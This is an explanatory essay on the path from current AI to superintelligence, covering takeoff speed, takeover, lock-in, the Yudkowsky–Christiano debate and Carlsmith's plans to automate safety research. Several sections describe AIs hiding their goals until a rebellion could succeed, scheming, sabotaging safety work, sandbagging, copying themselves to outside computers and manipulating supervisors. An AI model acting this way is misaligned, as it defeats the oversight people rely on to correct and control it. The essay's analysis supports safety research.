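# The stages between today's AI and superintelligence, and what humans can still influence

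## What lies between today's systems and superintelligence

Superintelligence usually means an AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. No such system exists. The AI of late 2026 writes software, runs experiments and proves theorems, but it depends on data centres that people build, power and can shut down. A system that could gather vast resources, or leave Earth, without anyone's consent is some way beyond today's AI. The intermediate stage is the period from now until such a system exists, and the practical question is what people can still change during it.

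Those who have thought about the period between today's AI and superintelligence disagree on how long it will last, whether the systems in it will do more good than harm, and whether anything people do during it will matter in the long run. Some of the disagreement arises because people use the same terms to mean different things. Two people who both predict a "fast takeoff" may expect quite different events, and "influence" can mean anything from delaying a product launch to shaping the next thousand years.

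### The stages

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best agents now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, whereas the systems of 2023 managed tasks of a few seconds. Agents become more useful as they take on longer tasks, but people supervise them less closely, because nobody reads every step of a two-day job the way they read a chatbot's answers.

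AI that automates AI research comes next on most lists. Full automation of coding is a separate and probably earlier milestone, which AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) calls the Automated Coder. Research also requires choosing problems, designing experiments and judging what the results mean. Once AI does all of that, its work contributes to its own improvement. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described the consequence by imagining an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, it could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

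In the modern version of Good's argument, an AI that is good at AI research alone could start the loop, whereas Good assumed a machine that was better than everyone at everything. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. They estimate that once AI reaches expert level in AI research, a single leading developer's computing hardware could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers at today's running costs, compared with the thousands of researchers that leading companies employ.

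An AI equal to the top expert in every field could also do AI research, if cost were no object, but a system that automates AI research might still be bad at assisting surgeons or negotiating. The broader system would affect chip design, medicine, law, military planning and persuasion, and therefore institutions that had no part in building it.

The next stage is AI that is moderately better than people at nearly everything. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, a blog essay from when GPT-4 was new, is largely about this stage and uses a simple model to show the value of a modest edge in ability. A weak programmer may plan twice as many steps as necessary and take twice as long over each, so the project takes four times as long. On a large project, the losses compound over many more levels. AI workers would also have advantages that have little to do with intelligence. They do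 not tire, and a team that depends on one member's knowledge can copy that member. But a brilliant crane operator can lift no faster than the crane, and the cost and duration of training runs limit AI research in the same way. The essay leaves open whether superintelligent researchers would be three times or a thousand times as productive as human ones, and expects this stage to be messy and to last years, if not decades. That forecast is old by the standards of the field, but the stage still seems important because it would give people practice in managing systems smarter than themselves while mistakes might still be recoverable.

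All of this could happen inside computers. An AI with its own industrial base would also control mines, factories, power plants and robots that can build more robots, so it would no longer depend on people for chips, electricity or repairs. Until then, humans can in principle withhold what the system needs. Greater intelligence alone does not quickly remove that dependence. Chan and colleagues point out that even generally superhuman AI might speed up technology only modestly, because experiments and building supply chains for specialised materials take time. An AI able to expand into space would have more energy and materials than are available on Earth, and would be out of reach of any human authority.

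### Why the order may change

Real systems are superhuman in some fields and weak in others, so they do not move through the stages listed above one at a time. Mathematics is the clearest current case of strength. *Alan's ASI indicators (first 50)* (Thompson, 2024), a tracker that has been updated since, reports that in October 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the exponential time hypothesis. This widely believed conjecture, some thirty years old, holds that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles must grow exponentially with their size. OpenAI wrote out the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and outside experts, including the hypothesis's original proposers, are to shepherd the result. As an example of weakness, the blogger thezvi judges in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI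 released in November, often fails to work out what its user wanted, even though it solves extremely hard problems. He is only one commentator, but he reports that most of the feedback he saw agreed.

Such unevenness could reorder the stages. AI research may be automated early, since it is digital work with many clear measures of success, and the companies that would automate it know it better than any other business. Robots could spread through factories before AI reaches expert level in most professions. A system could also be dangerous to people without being better than them at everything. Great skill at breaking into computers and some skill at persuasion might be enough.

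The order in which AI abilities arrive also affects how well people can respond, and could make the same overall level of ability much safer or much more dangerous. Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus copies and spreads itself, whereas people have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine and give it to one recipient at a time. If models that can design pathogens come before good safeguards against misuse, the defence starts late and moves slowly. In cyber security, attack and defence are both largely digital, so the two could keep pace.

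### Three meanings of takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence. The most literal measure is elapsed time, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom used in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined a fast takeoff as one lasting minutes, hours or days, a moderate one as months or years, and a slow one as decades or more. His concern was how much time people would have to react. In a takeoff of hours, only preparations already in place would matter. A takeoff of decades would leave time for new institutions, treaties and several generations of safety research.

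Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed using world output as the measure instead in his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year; at 3 per cent, it takes more than two decades. Even a slow takeoff would therefore be extremely fast by historical standards. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French centre for AI safety, cites Christiano's description of it as resembling the Industrial Revolution, but ten to a hundred times faster. In a slow takeoff, as he defines it, AI visibly transforms the economy before growth becomes explosive. Companies, courts and governments would then have dealt with powerful AI, and made mistakes with it, before the most dangerous systems arrive.

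A third question is continuity, which concerns the size of the jump between one system and the next. Progress can be very quick and still continuous if new models come out every few weeks and each is only somewhat better than the last. It can also be slow on average but arrive in leaps. CeSIA treats continuity as a measure of surprise, and contrasts the atomic bomb, a sudden jump in explosive power, with the steady improvement of computer processors. Continuity matters for testing because a safety measure that works on one system will probably work on the next if the two differ little. That inference is much weaker after a large jump. One possible cause of a jump is what CeSIA calls a hardware overhang, in which the computers to run many capable systems already exist when the first such system appears. The estimate that one developer's existing machines could run millions of AI researchers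 describes such an overhang.

The same takeoff can easily be classified differently under the three measures. Suppose that AI companies went from human-level AI to superintelligence in eighteen months, through a long series of small improvements, and used the systems mainly for their own research, so that the wider economy grew at its ordinary rate until the end and then doubled within a year. That takeoff is moderate on Bostrom's scale, fast by Christiano's test, since no four-year doubling came first, and also continuous. It would be slow under the definition in CeSIA's chapter, which counts improvement over "months or years" as slow. For people hoping to use the intermediate stage, the length of the takeoff limits how much work they can do, while its effect on the economy largely determines how many others will have noticed that the work needs doing.

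### What influence means, and how it can end

Influence, in this debate, is best understood as a lasting change in the outcome. Suppose a government delays a powerful system by a year. The delay counts as influence if researchers use the year to find and fix a flaw in how companies train such systems, but not if everything afterwards goes as it would have gone anyway. Even then, the extra year may have been worth having for its own sake. This standard is demanding because most of what people do has no lasting effect. Meeting it is not hopeless, because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, and what goes into one generation, good or bad, can pass to the next. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, could "poison" the development of later ones.

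People could lose their influence through an AI takeover, in which a misaligned system, or a great many copies of it, gains enough control over computers, money, weapons or industry that humans can no longer correct it or switch it off. Chan and colleagues describe the extreme outcomes of losing control as the marginalisation or extinction of humanity.

Other people could also bring it about. They would need what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others. That actor could be an AI, but it could equally be a company, a state, or a small group inside either. Fast progress makes such leads easier to obtain. If AI research ran ten times faster than now, a developer six months ahead of its rivals would be ahead by five years' worth of progress at today's pace. CeSIA therefore expects a fast takeoff to favour a single winner and a slower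 one to leave several contenders roughly level. Chan and colleagues argue that, within states, existing checks on power work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the rest. Anyone who seizes power today also needs soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and automating their work would reduce the number of people whose cooperation is needed.

Lock-in is a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, that becomes nearly impossible to reverse. It can follow a takeover or a coup, but it can also happen without either. Several governments could agree on a permanent division of the world's resources, or a society could build its present moral opinions into AI systems that then enforce them permanently. A guarantee of basic rights that no later government could repeal would also be lock-in, so lock-in isn't necessarily bad. Whatever is locked in, later generations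 would have little left to decide, which makes the period just before lock-in unusually important.

Gradual loss of control is harder to date, because no single event marks it. People hand over one task after another to AI, each time for a sensible reason, and institutions that used to depend on human workers, voters and soldiers come to depend on them less and to serve them less. The same process happens on a smaller scale inside AI companies. As staff do less of the research, they lose chances to notice faults and the expertise to fix them.

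Any of these endings could come before superintelligence. AI at the level of human experts might be enough for a seizure of power, and a gradual loss of control could begin with weaker systems. People could still keep changing course long after the intermediate stage ends if the most capable systems reliably did what people intended and power over those systems stayed divided.

### Late 2026, and five views of what comes next

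The newest systems stand between agents that work for hours or days and AI that automates AI research. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon all appeared between 9 and 18 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, which spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the maker of Claude. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. It also judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. Staff use the models mainly as assistants, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*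 (2026), and METR acknowledged that its index covers easily checked tasks and may overstate the real gain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers must take much on trust. OpenAI made a bolder claim in September when it presented GPT-6 Astra as the beginning of the "AGI era", in the words of International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that outperforms people at most tasks. That would put the model far along these stages, but Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's own debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete. The physical stages have hardly begun. Thompson lists a November trial in which a humanoid robot sorted metal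 brackets at two Mercedes-Benz plants with a 96 per cent success rate, which is impressive but still very far from robots that build factories.

Informed people hold five quite different views of the stage between today's AI and superintelligence. Some think it will be too short, or the systems in it too dangerous, for anyone to make good use of it. Others expect moderately capable systems, which can do valuable research but cannot overpower human institutions, to do much of the work of making their successors safe. A third group doubts this whole picture and regards AI as a normal technology that will spread over decades and remain under human control. A fourth thinks people will settle much of the long-run outcome before superintelligence arrives, through the distribution of power and the rules they adopt. A fifth wants governments to lengthen this stage through capability restraint, the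 deliberate slowing or stopping of work on more capable AI.

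## The view that the intermediate stage will be too short or too dangerous to use

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, takes the least hopeful view of the intermediate stage. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for a very fast takeoff since at least 2008, and in 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made their case to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that moderately capable systems will exist, but doubt that these systems will help people survive superintelligence, because the stage will pass too quickly or because any AI strong enough to give decisive help will also be strong enough to take over.

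Their case depends on the difficulty of alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that he would settle for a powerful AI that could perform some decisive feat of engineering with less than an even chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple methods that turn out to work. But he doubts that they can find those methods in the time they have, without the long run of failures that other sciences have learned from.

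### Why AI may cross the human range quickly

Human minds might sit very close together on the scale of all possible minds. AISafety.info, an introductory website on the subject, compares intelligence with physical size. People differ in height, but only within a small part of the range of sizes found in the universe. If intelligence is similar, an AI that improves steadily will spend little time at any level that people would recognise as human. Go and chess programs went from matching the best players to being too strong to benefit from human advice in only a few years. Yudkowsky's preferred example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself and surpassed human knowledge of the game in about a day. Growth in computing could also shorten this stage. AISafety.info calculates that if effective computing power kept rising tenfold a year, AI would go from the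 equivalent of one human brain to the equivalent of all of them in only a decade.

Board games are weaker evidence for a short intermediate stage than they seem. Chess programs took about forty years to go from playing their first full games in the 1950s to beating the world champion in 1997, and only their progress beyond the best humans was quick. Games are also unusually easy to improve at because a program can play itself millions of times and learn immediately who won, whereas a medical researcher may wait years to find out whether an idea was right.

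Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, relies more on evidence from evolution. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same structure. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If intelligence became sharply harder to improve near the human level, the fossil record should show a slowdown, but he finds no sign of one. He also sees no reason for the difficulty to jump just above the human level, since evolution equipped people so poorly for some mental work that most cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads.

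An AI could also use its gains in ability to improve its own design, which no animal has been able to do. Yudkowsky illustrates the effect with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A reactor's behaviour depends on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. The doubling took that long only because a small share of the neutrons were delayed. If the undelayed neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi understood neutrons well enough to raise k in small steps and shut the reaction down after 28 minutes, but AI developers have no comparable theory of intelligence.

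For AI, the corresponding question is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible, and how soon. Yudkowsky argued that each improvement would make a great deal more possible almost at once, because an AI can rewrite its own software without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. He therefore expected a self-improving AI either to get stuck, as every AI had by 2013, or to break through and accelerate, with little in between. His reasoning was informal, and he called the size of the returns from self-improvement an open problem, so his estimate of the time from the start of sustained self-improvement to superintelligence ranged from seconds to years.

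### Why weaker systems may be poor practice

A short stage could still be useful if the safety methods that worked on each system kept working on the next. Yudkowsky expects them to fail just when failure becomes fatal. Developers have to test a method on AI that is too weak to do serious harm and then rely on it with AI that is strong enough to do so, and some faults appear only after that change. For example, an AI has no reason to hide its goals until it understands that people would correct them, and no real opportunity to overpower people until it might succeed. Developers can set up such situations for weaker systems, but he expects the resulting training to produce shallow fixes that would fail in a superintelligence.

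One argument for this view draws on human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, and for most of prehistory human desires served that end fairly well. Then technology advanced very quickly by evolutionary standards, and contraception let people satisfy some of those desires without having children. Training might likewise give an AI goals that match its developers' wishes only under the conditions of training. Its abilities would hold up better than its goals in new conditions, because false beliefs lead to failures that prompt correction. Engineers who rely on a wrong theory build bridges that fall down, but no similar failure corrects a goal that fits the developers' wishes in every test and departs from them elsewhere. This is a serious worry, though human evolution is a single case, and developers can examine an AI before releasing it, which has no equivalent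 in natural selection.

### Only one attempt

Engineers normally learn from failure, and people could survive many failures of weak AI. If they fail to align an AI that can take over, nobody will be able to learn from the mistake. Yudkowsky calls the first attempt to align such an AI the "first critical try" and regards the need to succeed on it as the main source of the danger. He thinks that with unlimited retries, people would find out within a hundred years which ideas worked. People may learn a great deal from weaker systems, but if a problem does not show up in those systems, they have to solve it on the first try.

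In his view, developers cannot escape the problem by building only weak systems, because someone else will build a strong one. In 2022 he guessed that five other developers would gain the ability to destroy the world within two years of the leading developer. The leader would therefore have to use its AI for a "pivotal act", one large action that stops anyone else from building a dangerous system. His example is destroying all the world's graphics processors, the chips that run AI. He does not recommend this, but uses it to indicate how much power the task requires. The ability to do this would make an AI dangerous, and a harmless AI, such as a chatbot that improves public debate, would not stop anyone. People must therefore use whatever influence they have before AI reaches that level, which is why MIRI favours an international treaty to halt development.

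Much of this view depends on whether governments could hold back every developer for a few decades. If they could, nobody would need a pivotal act, and a harmless system that sped up safety research would be well worth having. Yudkowsky answers that restraint only postpones the deadline unless progress in both hardware and algorithms stops everywhere.

### Smart enough to help, too weak to rebel

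Many researchers hope that moderately capable AI will do the alignment research that people cannot finish in time. In 2025, defenders of the pessimistic view replied that no AI will be clever enough to solve alignment but too weak to rebel. They argued that the work would require an AI that surpasses the best human experts in AI research, philosophy and most other computer-based work, and that many fast copies of such a system might already be able to take over. The AI would also come to understand its own goals. Because human instructions conflict and leave gaps, a useful AI has to weigh its developers' competing aims sensibly, and it could apply the same skill to its own aims. After the equivalent of years of thought about the motives of AI systems, it would notice that its goals differ from its developers' and question why it should help them.

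A suitable level of ability might exist in principle, but the range would be narrow. Current training methods are too crude to produce a system within it, and companies competing for greater capability would not stop there.

One can accept some of the argument's premises without the others. One premise is that the AI starts out misaligned. Defenders of the argument reply that this is part of the problem they are posing, since anyone who could give a powerful AI the right goals would not need its help to solve alignment. They must also assume that an AI that notices its goals differ from its developers' will turn against them instead of continuing its work, and that partial progress on alignment makes stronger AI hardly any safer.

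Supporters of using AI for safety research argue that less capable systems can help without solving alignment themselves, by multiplying the labour of human researchers who remain in charge. These researchers need only produce systems that are slightly more capable than top human experts and trustworthy enough to be given the research, so they do not have to align a vastly superhuman mind themselves. Such systems would have to refrain from plotting against their developers and make a real effort on tasks that are hard to check, but they would not need to share every human value. Even an AI that knows it is misaligned might do useful work under close supervision. Supporters concede that an AI able to do all of the safety research could probably seize control if it were misaligned, so people would have to establish its goals before relying on it.

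The pessimists reply that nobody knows how to give even a weak AI specific goals, so weak systems may be nearly as hard to align as powerful ones. The remaining disagreement is about whether alignment consists of thousands of manageable tasks, which more labour would solve, or requires a few ideas of genius, which a million competent researchers might never reach. The pessimists argue fairly convincingly that nobody can safely hand over all the work to an AI whose goals are unknown, but they have not shown that AI assistance is worthless. Experiments in which AI systems do safety research are a better guide to whether it helps than arguments about an AI that can do everything.

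### The debate with Paul Christiano

The pessimists' case is easier to make if dangerous systems arrive with little warning. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano argued that they will not, because whenever someone can build something impressive, someone could have built a slightly worse version a little earlier. A slightly worse version of a revolutionary AI would still be enormously useful, so AI should transform the economy before it can overpower anyone. He therefore predicted a slow takeoff in his sense, in which world output first doubles over a four-year period. MIRI (2021) published Yudkowsky's September 2021 commentary on the essay, along with the conversation that followed between the two. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

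Yudkowsky predicted that growth would stay near 5 per cent a year until AI killed everyone within seconds. He accepted that every system has precursors, but argued that a system with 95 per cent of the technology need not have even 10 per cent of the effect. The first nuclear reactor was very nearly self-sustaining an hour before it became so, and that hour made no difference to the world. Regulation is one reason for the gap. He pointed out that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy caused the rest of the delay, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change little.

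An AI's behaviour could also change suddenly even if its ability to hide its actions improved gradually. It would behave well while it could hide only 95 per cent of what it was doing, because it would expect its operators to catch it, but it might misbehave once it was sure it could hide everything.

The two then argued about chimpanzees, which have most of the biological machinery of human intelligence but far less than a tenth of the human effect on the world. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a small change in design can open up many fields at once. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so it left easy improvements unmade. He expected AI companies, which look for usefulness directly, to find such improvements early. For similar reasons, he expected AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is great at it. Astral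 Codex Ten concludes that the chimpanzee comparison deserves little weight. It adds that evolution did pass through intermediate forms, for about seven million years. On an admittedly forced comparison, in which the 500 million years since the Cambrian correspond to the history of AI since 1955, that period corresponds to about one year.

So far, events look more like the world Christiano described. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic, where AI still needs people for the most important work, is roughly what we would expect from AI that is mediocre at improving itself. The economic predictions can't be judged yet, because both men expected ordinary growth at first.

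### Evidence from past technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) looked for sudden jumps in 38 trends across about 21 areas, including ship size, bridge spans and explosives. The researchers calculated how many years of progress at the previous rate each new data point represented. They called a jump large if it represented at least a century of progress, and robust if they judged that it clearly broke with the earlier trend. Ten events met both criteria, and 32 per cent of the trends contained at least one such jump. The group treats that figure as a rough upper limit because it deliberately picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. On average, only 1.4 per cent of the new data points in a trend were large, robust jumps. A separate count, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, lists 12 big jumps among 50 technologies.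 Its author supposes, for comparison, that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter criteria, which would give a rate of 8 per cent.

The AI trends in the study were smooth. The rating of the best chess program never moved more than ten years ahead of its trend between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the image-recognition system whose success in 2012 helped start the current era of AI, was not more than ten years ahead of its trend either, although there were only two earlier years of competition results to compare it with.

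Nuclear weapons fit Yudkowsky's picture best. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power, and then the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 times. The first non-stop transatlantic flight is a closer parallel to the worry about AI. Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* that aeroplanes had been getting faster for years but could not compete with ships on that route until their range reached about 1,600 miles. The first plane to make the crossing, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the quickest liner, so years of gradual progress appeared in the record for crossing speed all at once. AI's ability to overpower human institutions could also arrive suddenly, because it may emerge only once several steadily improving skills are all good enough. Grace adds that anyone who had watched rocket speeds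 could plausibly have predicted the similar jump that came with intercontinental missiles. People who measure the right abilities may therefore see a threshold coming.

One pattern in the study supports Christiano's view. Of the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, 11 contained a jump of at least a century's progress. None of the six trends that tracked how well a product served its purpose contained such a jump. One would expect this if people take the easy gains in whatever they are trying to improve, although six trends is a very small sample.

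Yudkowsky would not accept a conclusion about AI drawn from ships and bridges. He argued in 2013 that past cases are a good guide only to new ones that resemble them, and that when everyone finds a different comparison obvious, the new case is probably too unlike any of them. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to his own comparisons with apes and atomic bombs. AI Impacts also counted only jumps much larger than his argument requires. Its study would not count a jump worth three years of progress, yet in a field as fast as AI, such a jump might take systems from assisting researchers to far outperforming them.

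### If progress is smooth but fast

Even if there are no jumps and a slightly better system appears every few weeks, the argument from the narrow human range is unaffected, because it concerns speed. There would still be a first system able to take over. Tests on its close predecessor would be a fairly good guide, but researchers would have only weeks to run them and act on the results.

Yudkowsky's point about concealment also still holds. If an AI behaves well only because a rebellion would fail, its good behaviour is no evidence of what it will do once a rebellion could succeed. The change in behaviour would be more abrupt if AI systems judged their chances accurately and were willing to wait. Overconfident or impatient systems would rebel early and fail, which would give people a warning.

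The claim that no AI can be both useful and safe is much weaker. If AI progress is smooth, there will be systems at every level of ability, including some that greatly help researchers but could not overpower a government. Their value depends on how much they get done before stronger systems replace them. If they made safety research ten times as productive for eighteen months, they would deliver fifteen years' worth of it at the earlier pace. But they would also speed up work on more capable AI, so safety research would gain on that work only if it received a larger share of companies' AI labour than it had of their human labour.

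## The view that moderately capable systems can do much of the safety work

Paul Christiano expects very useful AI to arrive before AI that can overpower people. If it does, people could use the earlier systems to make the later ones safe. Several other researchers also expect AI to do most of this work. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, hopes that deliberately limited systems could do a great deal of alignment research, with other AI systems criticising their work. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, studies how developers might get good work even from systems that are trying to withhold it.

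The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, has developed the view most fully, in a series of essays on how to solve the alignment problem. He warns readers not to take false comfort from the essays, because he thinks the world is on an extremely dangerous course. But he thinks one of the most important things people can still control is how much AI labour goes into safety work, and how safe and effective that labour is.

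### The safety range and the three security factors

Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, describes each AI developer by two levels of capability. The capability frontier is the most powerful AI the developer has built or used so far. The safety range runs up to the most powerful AI it could build and use safely. The developer has to keep the frontier inside the range at every step on the way to superintelligence. This picture is deliberately simplified, since real abilities do not lie on a single scale. No system is perfectly safe either, so a developer has to decide how much risk it will accept before it can say where its range ends.

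Carlsmith names three "security factors" that determine whether the frontier stays inside the range. Safety progress extends the range. It includes work on an AI's motives and on limiting what the AI could do if its motives were bad, for example through tighter control of its computers and better defences in the outside world. Risk evaluation establishes where the frontier and the range are now and where the next system will fall. Its tools include tests for dangerous abilities, forecasts, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Capability restraint means holding the frontier back when the range has not grown enough. A cautious company can do this alone, and governments can require it of everyone.

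He compares the situation to exploring a dark cave in which patches of slime release poison gas if touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime safely and a weak torch to find it with. The lamp stands for safety progress and the torch for risk evaluation. Restraint is the explorers' ability to stand still until they have cleared the way. Strength in one factor cannot fully make up for weakness in another, since a powerful lamp is of little use to explorers who cannot see where to point it.

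Carlsmith also separates the difficulty of the problem from the quality of the response. People can't control whether ordinary training methods tend to produce AI that plots against its developers, but they can choose how much to invest in finding out and how to respond if the answer is yes. He therefore wants to widen the range of difficulty levels that humanity would survive, rather than guarantee safety in the worst case. A developer that would accept only a mathematical proof of safety might neglect less demanding measures that would have been enough.

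The model's conditions are harder to meet with many developers, because each has its own capability frontier and safety range. Fear of a careless rival may also make a careful company less careful. Some safety measures help everyone, such as publishing research, sharing tests and fixing vulnerabilities in important software. Carlsmith also includes "backdrop capacity", a general factor covering everything that makes a society competent, such as honest institutions and good public discussion. AI could improve or damage all of these.

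### Two feedback loops and the zone between them

In what Carlsmith calls the AI capabilities feedback loop, developers use more capable AI to build even more capable AI. In the AI safety feedback loop, they safely use more capable AI to get better at handling such systems. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is most afraid of a world in which the capabilities loop runs at full speed while safety still depends on human researchers, who are slow and few. Unless alignment needs little work, only severe restraint could then keep frontier AI within the range that developers can handle safely, and he doubts that people would show enough restraint.

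In an April 2025 talk at Anthropic, published as *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he said that the safety loop has to outpace or restrain the capability loop at every stage. AI could help the safety loop stay ahead by doing alignment research, and could help restrain the capability loop by forecasting dangers, helping negotiators or monitoring who is training large models. Safety work in this sense includes much more than alignment research, and people can fairly easily check the results of many of its tasks, such as finding flaws in software.

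The best time for such work is in what Carlsmith calls the "sweet spot", when AI is capable enough to be radically useful for safety but could not take over the world given the countermeasures people have in place. Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI doubt that any usable sweet spot exists. But as Carlsmith defines it, its upper limit depends on people's defences as well as the AI's capabilities. Better computer security and closer monitoring would raise that limit, since a system that could take over a badly defended world might fail in a well-defended one. Better methods of getting useful work out of existing systems would reduce the lower limit. AI could help make some of these improvements, so Carlsmith thinks the sweet spot is an especially good place to slow down.

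A reader commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research* raised a serious doubt about the race between the loops. Developers can eventually measure progress in capability by simple metrics such as revenue or the output of chip factories, but they have only their own fallible judgement to assess alignment. They can also recover from a failed attempt to make AI more capable, whereas a failure of alignment may be permanent. If so, capability research may be easier to automate than alignment research, and equal amounts of AI labour would not produce equal progress on the two.

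### An illustrative example

A toy calculation shows how the race between the loops could play out. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured a safety range. Suppose the range starts at four times the capability of the frontier, capability doubles every 4 months, and the range doubles every 6. After a year, capability has grown eightfold and the range fourfold, so the range is twice the frontier. After two years, capability has grown 64-fold and the range 16-fold, so the two are equal.

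| Illustrative case | Capability doubles every | Safety range doubles every | How long the margin lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 4 months | 6 months | 24 months |
| AI labour speeds up safety work only | 4 months | 4.5 months | 72 months |
| AI labour speeds up both by a third | 3 months | 4.5 months | 18 months |
| Restraint slows capability | 6 months | 6 months | It never closes |
| Restraint, with AI labour for safety | 6 months | 4.5 months | It grows, doubling every 18 months |

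The margin shrinks at a speed set by the gap between the two rates, so making safety work a third faster closes most of that gap and triples the time available. AI that speeds up both kinds of work equally widens the gap, and the margin would disappear six months sooner even though safety researchers would get more done each month. When a company reports large gains in safety research from its AI, outsiders therefore also need to know how much the AI has sped up the other kind of work.

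In this model, even a six-month pause can postpone the crossing by 18 months. Suppose the developer stops advancing capability for six months after the first year, while safety work continues at its old pace. The range doubles during the pause, which restores the original fourfold margin. The developer then has another 24 months before the crossing, which moves from month 24 to month 42. This assumes that researchers can make progress on existing systems, without new ones to study.

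Poor risk evaluation can undo all of this. If the safety range extends to only twice the frontier at the start, rather than four times, the margin lasts 12 months instead of 24. A developer that believes it has the fourfold margin will then leave its safety range halfway through the period it thinks is safe, and may not notice at the time.

The steady doublings are the least realistic part of the example. Capability would probably accelerate as AI took over more of the research. The safety range might grow in jumps, or it might stop growing at a level where existing methods no longer work, which is roughly what Yudkowsky predicts. In that case, extra labour would extend the range only if it produced new methods.

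### Objections and Carlsmith's replies

The first basic concern Carlsmith lists about using AI for safety is evaluation. Developers who cannot tell good research from bad cannot get an AI to do good research or rely on what it produces. He replies that much alignment research is like ordinary science, where people run experiments and test predictions, and that science has a good record of judging such work. He worries more about conceptual questions, which people can settle only by thinking and arguing, such as whether an overall argument for a system's safety is sound. He would therefore automate experimental research first and use a huge amount of it to improve the methods for judging conceptual research.

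He takes some comfort in the fact that companies face the same problem whenever they try to automate difficult work, so they will spend heavily on solving it. But he admits that the solutions could come too late, and that mistakes in alignment do more harm. An AI that cheats on a test of a new training method may waste an expensive training run, while one that cheats on alignment research may leave the company with a successor that is trying to escape its control.

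Another concern is that the AI will scheme, meaning that it will secretly work against its developers in pursuit of its own aims. It could sabotage safety research while working honestly on everything else, so that only the capability loop got the full benefit of its work. It could also "sandbag", or deliberately perform below its ability. Ordinary scientific review is a poor defence, since reviewers in physics or biology rarely have to assume that the researcher wants the whole project to fail.

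Carlsmith gives three replies. First, the earliest systems able to do this research might not scheme at all. In 2025 he thought that the models of the time were quite unlikely to be scheming, and that research-level AI would probably resemble them if it came soon. Individual research tasks also do not obviously require long-term goals, because one system can design an experiment and another can analyse it without either caring about the future of the world. Second, if scheming does arise, weaker AI could help people detect and prevent it. Third, as a last resort, developers could use systems that may be scheming for work whose results they can check thoroughly. He finds this option frightening. He would first look for another plan, such as slowing down, and would use this one only long enough to produce systems that do not scheme.

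That last option also depends on preventing AI that does safety work from using its opportunities to do harm directly. It might copy itself to outside computers or manipulate the people who supervise it. Carlsmith proposes closing off these routes, but this is harder in some uses than in others. For example, he considers military AI that enforces limits on other developers unusually dangerous because the job itself requires power over people.

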